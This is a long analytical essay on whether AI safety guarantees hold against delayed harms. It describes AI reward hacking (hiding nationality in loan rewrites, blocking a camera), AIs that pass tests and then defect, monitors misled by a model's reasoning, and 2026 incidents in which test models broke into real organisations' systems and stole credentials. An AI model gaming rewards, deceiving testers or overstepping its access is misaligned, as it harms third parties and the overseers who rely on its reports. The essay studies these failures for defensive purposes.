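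### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the safety of a short horizon while still producing an AI that acts sensibly over a long one. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does, each action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, the AI maximises only

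r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the action's results.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for an idealised model of training, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

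They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Its reward for the program depended on how many of those tests the program passed. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.
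- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described one Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an identical English teacher's with concern. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
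- **Pushing boxes.** A simple simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. An agent with a long planning horizon used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in and scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

In the language-model experiments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how they assigned credit. In the box task, the researchers also varied how many steps of later reward the agent took into account, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors there was some horizon at which it did well without cheating.

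The hacking came back when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. For delayed harm, waiting ten years to see how an AI's advice turned out and then rewarding the AI accordingly would use the best evidence, but it would also give the AI a reason to influence what happens in those years, including how people measure the result.

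MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. Buying a container or releasing a fish is a single step, so preventing harm from either depends on the overseer recognising the danger. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. This would be hard to do for an AI that advises on pathogens, because one paragraph of advice might be enough to have such an effect.

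The other drawback is weaker performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with the help of a move that experts first thought was a mistake. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. But they warned that training an AI against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

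### Short-sighted learners that looked ahead anyway

The timer and MONA both depend on the assumption that an AI trained on short-term reward will behave as if only the short term matters. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can be false even for very simple learners.

In one game, a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current turn and adds one point to the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a turn, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always scores higher on the current turn, so a learner that considers only that turn should defect.

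Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Many cooperated once population-based training was added, even though each still counted only its present reward. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had been cooperating entered each comparison with a bonus from its previous move, so it was more likely to survive and be copied.

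Q-learning, a common method, could fail even without such selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher, so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

Renewing an AI's deployment could have the same effect as selecting among learners. Suppose a company runs 100 AI advisers on monthly contracts, and each month it replaces the 20 that customers rate lowest with copies of the 20 they rate highest. An adviser that makes customers dependent on it this month may get better ratings next month. After a few years, most of the advisers might encourage dependence, even though no adviser's objective extends beyond the month. Davidad's related condition for pausing an AI between runs is that training must not pass credit from the later run back to the earlier one.

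Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner received the benefit of each cooperative move. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some runs with few learners and very frequent comparisons. The method didn't work well in a simulated news service where the articles shown to readers changed their interests. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. It didn't increase these changes among learners that were less than 60% accurate, so tests of weak systems might not show what stronger ones will do. Moving AIs around would also be difficult in practice, because real settings such as countries don't have copies to move them between.

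These were small learners in artificial settings, so the results don't show how common the problem is in large models. But the loan experiment later produced something similar in a language model. The model itself was trained to optimise only one step ahead, yet its influence on another system's decision counted towards its reward. Farquhar and colleagues also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model might learn goals of its own that extend beyond the reward used to train it. In that case, training it over a short horizon wouldn't necessarily stop it from pursuing longer-term goals.

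### Whether anyone can test a system that might wait

An AI whose goals extend past the deadline may have a reason to behave well until then. If a harmful AI expects people to stop it when it misbehaves early, its best plan is to behave like a harmless one, so observers can't tell the two apart.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two colleagues argued that some advanced AIs cannot be tested both safely and informatively. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which they define as algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by Cohen's institute, explains that testers can find out whether an AI would escape human control only by giving it a chance to escape. The AI might take a real chance, but if the chance is fake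 and the AI realises this, it has a reason to pass the test so that people will deploy it.

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. On the podcast, Cohen said deceiving the AI might work for years and hundreds of papers might report success, but that evidence would not apply to the first system that saw through the deception.

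*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that models that recognise a test may behave differently in real use. Testers can make tests harder to recognise. In 2025, several leading models did no better than chance at telling one set of simulated coding sessions from real ones. Such tests are useful for models that fail to recognise them, but Cohen's argument concerns more capable systems, and a tester may not know when a model has become capable enough to recognise a test.

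*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by how long a sequence of actions they can carry out on their own. Regulators could probably measure this more easily than an AI's goals. But the length of a sequence is a poor guide to how long its effects last. An AI can release a fish in one action, and the effects may last much longer than those of tidying a database, which might take thousands of actions.

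The testing argument applies to evidence from behaviour, not to formal proofs. If a verifier proves that a controller stays within its limits for every input the model allows, the proof holds whether or not the controller can recognise a test. This is one of the better reasons to want proofs about advanced AI, although nobody can yet produce them for the kind of system Cohen describes.

How much an AI gains by waiting therefore depends on why people renew its deployment. If officials renew it because nothing went wrong in the last 30 windows, waiting works, because an AI that was waiting would also behave well for those 30 windows. If they require a new proof before each window that the world will still be recoverable when it ends, past good behaviour doesn't help the AI get renewed. Even then, waiting could help if the people who provide the backup lose their skills in the meantime and the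 world model still includes those skills.

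## Whether early signs can stand in for the harm itself

A verifier that can't compute ten years ahead can still check for an early sign that would appear today. In the river example, it can check the rule "nobody releases a foreign fish" over a single afternoon, instead of checking "the native fish never die out" over decades. The release is a precursor, meaning an observable early condition that a specification forbids in place of the later harm.

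Using precursors also reduces the problem of harm being delayed past a deadline. If a regulator requires a waste container with walls thick enough to last 100 years, the AI has to meet that requirement on the day it buys the container, so it can't pass by choosing one that leaks in year six.

### When a precursor is enough

A precursor is sound if every route to the harm passes through it, and does so within the window of the action that contributes to the harm and before the point of no return. Showing that an action won't produce a sound precursor therefore also shows that the action won't contribute to the harm, however many years the harm would take. If the verifier checks a plan before anyone carries it out, the precursor can also occur at the point of no return, as the release of the fish does.

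A precursor doesn't have to lead to the harm. The rule would still be sound even if most released fish died within a week. A precursor therefore differs from a bad prefix, after which the harm is certain.

An early sign can't stand in for a harm just because the two are correlated. Suppose 95% of past outbreaks of a cattle disease began when a farmer bought an infected animal, and the rest came from wild deer. Buying animals is an excellent predictor of the disease, but a herd can still catch it from deer even if the farmer never buys any. Sick cattle are part of every outbreak, but by the time a farmer notices them it may be too late to save the herd. And if infected animals look healthy for three weeks, a check for symptoms the day after a purchase will find nothing.

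Someone still has to make the long-term prediction that the harm cannot happen without the precursor happening first. But experts can make this prediction once and reuse it for many actions, as they do with a train's stopping distance.

### Ruling out entry into human cells

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* makes the clearest attempt at a sound precursor to a pandemic. It proposes a test that passes a virus only if none of its proteins could let it into human cells. The verifier would model each pairing of a viral protein and a human surface protein in a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius.

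The amount of work depends on the number of pairings, not on how long a pandemic takes. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 5,000 kinds of surface protein, the test would require 50,000 short calculations. It can be run before anyone makes the virus, because the sequence determines the proteins. Ammann describes the test as a sound overapproximation, which means it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous, including those that would do no harm once inside.

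The test may not cover every route to harm. A virus has to enter human cells to infect people, so for viral infections the claim that harm requires entry is close to true by definition. But bacteria and toxins can harm people in other ways, and a crop disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. The test also assumes that the list of human surface proteins is complete, and that entry never depends on a combination of proteins that looks harmless when modelled in pairs.

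Evolution is a harder problem. Animal viruses sometimes adapt to people, so a virus that can't enter human cells today might be able to in five years. The precursor would then appear, but long after the window had ended. To cover this case, the verifier would have to check every sequence the virus might plausibly evolve into, and the number of those sequences grows very quickly with each additional mutation.

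### What medicine requires of an early sign

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. They often want to know whether a treatment prevents deaths, but finding out can take years. They therefore measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into two criteria:

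λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The upper line means that once we know how a patient's surrogate has changed, knowing their treatment adds no information about their risk of death. The lower line means that the surrogate carries information about that risk. He also had to exclude cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly and leave the average risk of death unchanged.

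A correlation between the surrogate and death supports only the lower line. The upper line fails if a treatment affects survival through what Prentice calls "pathways that bypass" the surrogate. For example, a cancer drug might shrink tumours but poison the patient.

Whether a surrogate is valid also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Prentice suggests that smoking histories might stand in for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes, but not in a trial of drugs meant to prevent the disease. An AI that invents new kinds of plan is in effect inventing new treatments, so a precursor that predicted harm from its earlier plans may not predict harm from the next one.

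Another of his examples closely resembles a verification horizon. Researchers might use deaths in the first two years of a trial as a surrogate for deaths over the whole follow-up. This is valid only if death rates after two years don't depend on the treatment. Treating a two-year guarantee as evidence of safety in year ten requires a similar assumption.

### Drugs that corrected the sign and raised mortality

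People who have had a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death if their hearts often produce premature beats. According to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed these beats, although nobody had verified that the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

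The trial recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried to find a drug, out of three candidates, that suppressed each patient's premature beats. They found one for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989 (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned them to keep taking their drug or to take a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because it excluded everyone whose premature beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

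After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients these two drugs. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%) had died. About two thirds of all the deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

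Premature beats predicted death, so they met Prentice's lower criterion. But the drugs increased the risk of death in some way that suppressing the beats didn't offset. For most of these patients, both drugs could have passed a specification that required fewer than six premature beats an hour.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs in the trial, argues that doctors went on to apply the result to many heart conditions that the trial hadn't studied. But a sign that fails for one group of patients may still work for others.

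### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Combining many early signs can work much better than relying on one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method with two steps. Researchers first take an existing dataset that records both early and late outcomes, and use it to learn

μ(s, x) = the average late outcome Y among people with early outcomes s and background x

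This prediction is the surrogate index. Researchers then run a new experiment, record only the early outcomes, and calculate the index for each participant. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.
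- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones, which is essentially Prentice's upper criterion.
- **Comparability:** early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in the old dataset and the new experiment.

No data can refute these assumptions in the situation the method is designed for, because nobody has yet observed the late outcome in the new experiment.

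Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on an experiment whose results they already had. In the late 1980s, a Californian programme called GAIN helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues held back the Riverside data from after the first six quarters and built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. The index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the benefit faded. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points, so its accuracy depended heavily on the length of the window.

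The agreement is impressive, but some of it is guaranteed because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. The late results also showed that the comparability assumption was false. People in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background, a difference that chance does not easily explain. The error happened to be too small to spoil the estimate.

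Most of the precision also came from the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the assumption that the early outcomes capture every route by which the programme affects the long-term outcome, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Researchers unwilling to assume surrogacy couldn't have said whether the programme helped or harmed people.

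*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) analysed the same experiment and found that the estimate came closer to the true effect with more quarters of data and more kinds of measurement. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have predicted the long-term results of past experiments. Such a library could help check an AI that designs job-training schemes. It would be much less useful for pandemics or the collapse of institutions, because there are few completed cases and no randomised experiments.

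### Lending rules that look fair on the day

A rule can also require something worthwhile in itself and still permit delayed harm. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied rules that require a bank to treat two groups of applicants equally. One rule requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, which anyone can check on the day the bank makes the loans. The loans' later effect on the borrowers depends on whether they can repay.

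Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 50% chance, and the other 40 don't get a loan under any policy. If the bank lends only to the 20 strongest applicants, their scores rise by 35 points on average, which raises the group's average by 7. Now suppose the bank lends to 60% of a much larger second group and has to lend to the disadvantaged group at the same rate. It then also lends to the 40 people with a 50% chance of repaying, who lose 25 points each on average. The disadvantaged group's average score falls by 3 points, even though the lending rates are equal.

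Liu and colleagues prove that such a rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that the same is true of a rule that requires equal lending rates among people who would repay. In their model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the average, provided that every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. In simulations based on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, the rules' effects matched the theory.

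But Liu and colleagues also find that fairness rules are more likely to help if a bank underestimates how well a group can repay. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses similar assumptions about how loans change borrowers, and gives conditions under which a fairer policy eventually costs the lender less too. For example, giving enough weight to the worse-off group eventually lowers the lender's costs if lending to that group's break-even applicants makes them less costly to the lender later than rejecting them would.

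They also point out that a lender that measures its performance by how accurately it predicts repayment can get better results because its borrowers have become less creditworthy. Somebody who is almost certain to default is easier to classify than somebody who might repay. A regulator who saw accuracy rise after deployment could mistake the harm for an improvement.

Whether equal lending helps or harms depends on how loans change borrowers, which is not part of the rule. Liu and colleagues propose making better scores for the disadvantaged group the direct goal, while limiting the bank's loss of profit. That requires a good model of delayed outcomes, but a precursor is supposed to make such a model unnecessary.

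### Why proxies weaken under optimisation

Athey and colleagues give an example from online advertising of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people aim at the measure. Clicks predict sales when advertisements are informative, because people click on products that interest them. If a company chooses advertisements to maximize clicks, it ends up with clickbait, which attracts people who have no interest in buying. Schools have a similar problem when teachers prepare pupils for a test at the expense of what the test was meant to measure.

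Measuring more early signs makes it harder for an AI to improve them all without increasing sales. Athey and colleagues suggest also recording how long visitors stay on the website, since clickbait might attract people who leave at once. But a confusing website could keep people there longer, and an AI that tries enough designs may find one that increases both clicks and time on the site without increasing sales.

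A proxy can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose an AI picks the plan with the highest safety score out of 1,000, and each score equals the plan's true safety plus a random error. If true safety and the errors both follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the chosen plan's lead over the average score is error, though the plan is still likely to be safer than average. But if a few of the errors are enormous, the AI will probably pick a plan with one of those errors, and the high score will be almost no evidence that the plan is safe.

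Optimisation makes the assumptions behind the surrogate index less likely to hold. It weakens surrogacy when the AI finds plans that change the early outcomes without changing the late one, and it weakens comparability when the AI's plans create situations unlike any in the old data. In the arrhythmia trial, doctors had only three drugs to choose from. An AI could search millions of compounds for the one that best suppresses premature beats, so it would have many more chances to find one that is also lethal.

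A sound precursor doesn't weaken in this way, because every route to the harm passes through it and no amount of searching will find one that avoids it. But soundness holds only relative to the world model, and an AI that searches hard enough may find a route the model leaves out. A precursor that covers 95% of routes could therefore be useful for screening plans that people write in good faith, but dangerous as the only limit on a capable optimiser.

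Dalrymple and colleagues say the gap between what people specify and what they intend is a central reason to worry about advanced AI. Specifying an unsound precursor instead of the harm itself widens that gap.

### The cost of covering every route

Any precursor becomes sound if it is broad enough. "The AI produces any output" is a sound precursor for every harm an AI could cause through its outputs, but forbidding it makes the AI useless.

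In trials of breast-cancer screening, researchers hoped to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. Prentice describes how hard it is to decide how broadly to define "advanced." The definition has to include enough cancers that those left out are very unlikely to kill. But it also has to be narrow enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had been screened, and these requirements conflict. A safety specification only has to be broad enough, though a broader one rejects more harmless plans.

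When the harm is rare, acting on an early sign can block many harmless actions for each harmful one. Suppose one DNA order in a million is dangerous, and a test catches every dangerous order but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Blocking every flagged order would then stop about 10,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one.

Ammann accepts that flagging everything that binds to human surface proteins would be too broad, because many useful drugs bind to them too. She would therefore allow a flagged sequence if scientists had an antibody that could neutralise it, and refuse it otherwise. Clinics would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring system would look for the flagged sequences in the environment.

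This would save many of the useful drugs, but the guarantee would again depend on a long-term prediction, which the precursor had made unnecessary. The original test prevents the harm if it covers every route, whereas the revised test allows some dangerous sequences because people could respond to them. Somebody therefore has to predict that the antibody will still work and will reach enough patients in time.

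Exceptions have the same effect. If a hospital asks to use a gene therapy that the test rejects, somebody has to judge whether that therapy is safe in the long run. The broader the precursor, the more often people will have to make such judgements.

### Institutional erosion and democracy indices

Nobody has identified an early sign that must precede every case of institutional erosion. A court can weaken because a government fills it with loyalists, because its budget shrinks, because officials ignore its rulings, or because its judges come to rely on an AI's drafts. A rule against any one of these would not prevent the others. The decline may also result from thousands of small decisions, and a check on any single decision might find no early sign.

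A government could cover more routes with a very broad rule, such as forbidding AI from taking part in any official decision, but it would lose most of the benefits of using AI. The rule would also not cover misleading articles written by AI, or companies that spend their profits from AI on lobbying.

Democracy indices offer a partial substitute. Organisations such as V-Dem and Freedom House rely heavily on expert judgement to score most countries each year on measures such as election fairness and press freedom. Researchers can use these scores to compare a country with its own past, which helps when the baseline moves. They could also estimate how often a fall in press freedom, for example, came before a wider decline.

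Such estimates would assume that past declines are comparable to one involving AI, which is doubtful. The declines on record happened in societies whose governments still needed their people. If AI removes that need, the same score could precede a much worse outcome. The scores could also become less reliable once governments try to improve them, as Goodhart's law predicts. A government that wanted a good rating could hold orderly elections and keep its courts open while its officials lost the ability to overrule an AI.

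The indices are therefore more useful for stopping an AI than for approving one. A regulator could reasonably refuse to renew an AI's role in government after a country's scores fell, but steady scores wouldn't be enough to justify renewing it.

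## Whether monitoring and institutions would catch delayed harm in time

Even if no early sign covers every route to a harm, people may still notice the harm itself and stop it before it becomes irreversible. A guarantee would then need to cover only the short term. The verifier would stop an AI from doing anything disastrous today, and doctors, journalists, regulators and courts would deal with whatever emerged later, as they already do with harms unrelated to AI.

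Societies have corrected some slow harms in this way. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites smoking and pedestrian road collisions in Britain, both of which rose and later fell. But neither harm had a deadline after which Britain could no longer reduce it, so a slow response could still work.

### Detection, response and the point of no return

Let D be the time from an action to the first detection of its harm, R the time from detection until a response takes effect, and T the time from the action to the point of no return. Correction prevents the harm only if

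D + R < T

Suppose an outbreak starts with one infection and doubles every four days, and contact tracers can contain up to 1,000 infections. The outbreak passes 1,000 after about 40 days, so T is 40 days. Doctors recognise the outbreak on about day 23, when 50 people are infected. If the response then takes two weeks, infections grow by a factor of

2^(14/4) ≈ 11.3

and reach about 570. The response arrives in time, with three days to spare. If it takes three weeks, there are about 1,900 infections by then, and the tracers can't cope.

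At this growth rate, doubling the number of infections the tracers can handle gains only four days, as does recognising the outbreak at 25 infections instead of 50. A slightly faster outbreak could cancel that gain. If infections doubled every three days, a two-week delay would multiply them by about 25, turning 50 infections into about 1,270.

Average delays aren't enough to show that the condition holds. Suppose detection usually takes 20 days and the response always takes ten, but one outbreak in ten goes unnoticed for more than 30 days. The response then comes too late one time in ten. Anyone who relies on correction has to estimate the longest plausible delay and the shortest plausible time to the point of no return, and the second estimate is itself a long-term prediction.

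### Adapting society to AI

Most work on the risks of advanced AI tries to change which systems developers build and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and note that two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. They therefore also recommend adaptation, which means changing the rest of society to reduce the harm from whatever AI is already available.

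"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign government. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). Avoidance and defence can work even if nobody notices the attack, but many remedies, such as rerunning a manipulated election, only work once somebody has detected the harm.

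Bernardi and colleagues say that a society has to keep repeating three steps to adapt: assess the risks, assess the possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure how well they work. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to do this. The cycle can start before any harm occurs. For example, two American research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected the spread of AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing new AI systems in stages, which gives people more time to prepare.

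They offer their examples as illustrations and do not claim that any particular measure would work. They also point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A response that slow would not meet the condition for a harm that becomes irreversible within a few years. They warn that some harms from AI could become permanent if left unchecked even temporarily.

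*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience to advanced AI through observable indicators. Like the early signs that medical researchers use, these indicators may poorly predict how a society copes with a real crisis. Drills test resilience more directly where they are possible. A city can practise restarting its power grid and time it, but nobody can run a realistic drill for restoring the independence of a country's courts.

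### The turn towards resilience in 2026

ARIA judged in its May 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme that timely international consensus on verifying gatekeepers had become less likely, and said it would focus on improving societal resilience instead. Six months earlier, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) had said the programme's conviction in its vision was unchanged. The programme has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for modelling and verification.

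Without agreement on gatekeepers, developers will probably release some powerful AI with no guarantee. Society would then have to cope with the immediate harms of unverified systems as well as the delayed harms of verified ones.

ARIA's plans for resilience mostly involve defence, including verified software and hardware and safer control systems for critical infrastructure. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In an American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. These defences block some routes to sudden harm but do little to help people notice slow harm. ARIA also lists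 epidemiology among possible later applications, and better epidemic models might speed up detection.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend only on aligning models or restricting access to them. They think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

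Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI. If they are right, many harms will also spread slowly, leaving more time to notice them. But people have to respond through the same slow organisations, so responses may take longer too. Organisations can also adopt AI faster than they learn to manage it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that this is already happening in America's critical infrastructure.

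### Monitoring an assumption that everyone believed

Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that monitoring would be pointless alongside a real guarantee. This can be answered well for harms the guarantee covers, because monitors test the model behind the guarantee. His complaint is stronger when monitoring is meant to catch harms that appear after the guarantee ends, because the proof provides no evidence about those harms and all the protection has to come from monitoring and response.

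Security tests in 2026 showed that a false assumption can persist when nobody checks it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. These tests involved no formal proof, but a proof that assumed the models were isolated would have guaranteed nothing, because they were not. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests' logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

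### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, all by 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

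In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of records, and staff found the incident in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during security tests in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, the company that ran those tests and Anthropic's, said it notified the relevant developers in late July and that the same security issues had caused incidents at several of them. Google publicly confirmed its incidents in September.

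| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Google's three | May | Late July, when Irregular notified developers | 2 to 3 months |

These delays are long given the favourable conditions. The developers had detailed written records and knew which AI had acted, and Anthropic needed only about a day to find three incidents once it looked. A harm that doubles every four days would grow about two-million-fold in twelve weeks. The break-ins didn't spread like that, but a self-copying program might. The delays also come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so they may understate how long such events typically go unnoticed.

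In one test, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. The removal came too late to prevent the theft, even though an hour is an excellent detection time by most standards.

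Detection should be faster now that developers are looking for such incidents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI case, because it treated as true the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation. A monitor that checks a model's claims about the world against independent evidence, such as network traffic, would be harder to mislead.

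### What reporting laws require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced AI, all of which include rules on reporting incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

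A harm that doubles every four days would grow about 13-fold in 15 days, but only 1.7-fold in 72 hours and 1.2-fold in 24 hours. However, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't found. In Anthropic's earliest case, at least 85 days passed before anyone knew there was an incident to report, so even reporting it immediately would have removed little of the total delay.

Reports can still help other developers detect a problem sooner. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. If the law ensured that other developers quickly heard about every such discovery, they could look for the same problem. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, so this benefit depends on how quickly that office warns other developers.

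Whether institutions would catch delayed harm in time also depends on which incidents the law covers. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). So in the state's view, the law didn't require the disclosure that led Anthropic to find its own incidents. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

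Incident reporting is even less suited to harms that build up gradually. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, describes critical safety incidents under SB 53 as model behaviour that causes or materially risks outcomes such as death or serious injury. If an AI wrongly refused one benefit claim in 500 at each of 1,000 offices, no single refusal would look like a critical incident, and there might be no particular day on which officials lost the ability to correct the mistakes.

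SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state an assessment every three months of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. These assessments are required even if no incident has occurred, but they don't cover what happens when thousands of customers come to rely on an AI. Two measures that Bernardi and colleagues mention would suit gradual harms better. Companies could report aggregate figures on how people use their systems, and institutions could share reports of small failures to reveal patterns. Drug regulators already collect reports of individually unremarkable side effects for this reason.

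### When AI is one cause among many

Showing that AI is responsible for a harm can take a long time, even with good statistics. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's causal role is often much more indirect and diffuse than that of smoking.

Suppose a country's appeal courts overturn an average of 1,000 judgments a year, and ordinary variation gives this number a standard deviation, σ, of 50. Judges then start using AI to draft their judgments, which leads to δ = 20 more reversals a year. If statisticians know the old average exactly and the years vary independently, the increase reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for evidence, after about

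n = (2σ/δ)² = (100/20)² = 25 years

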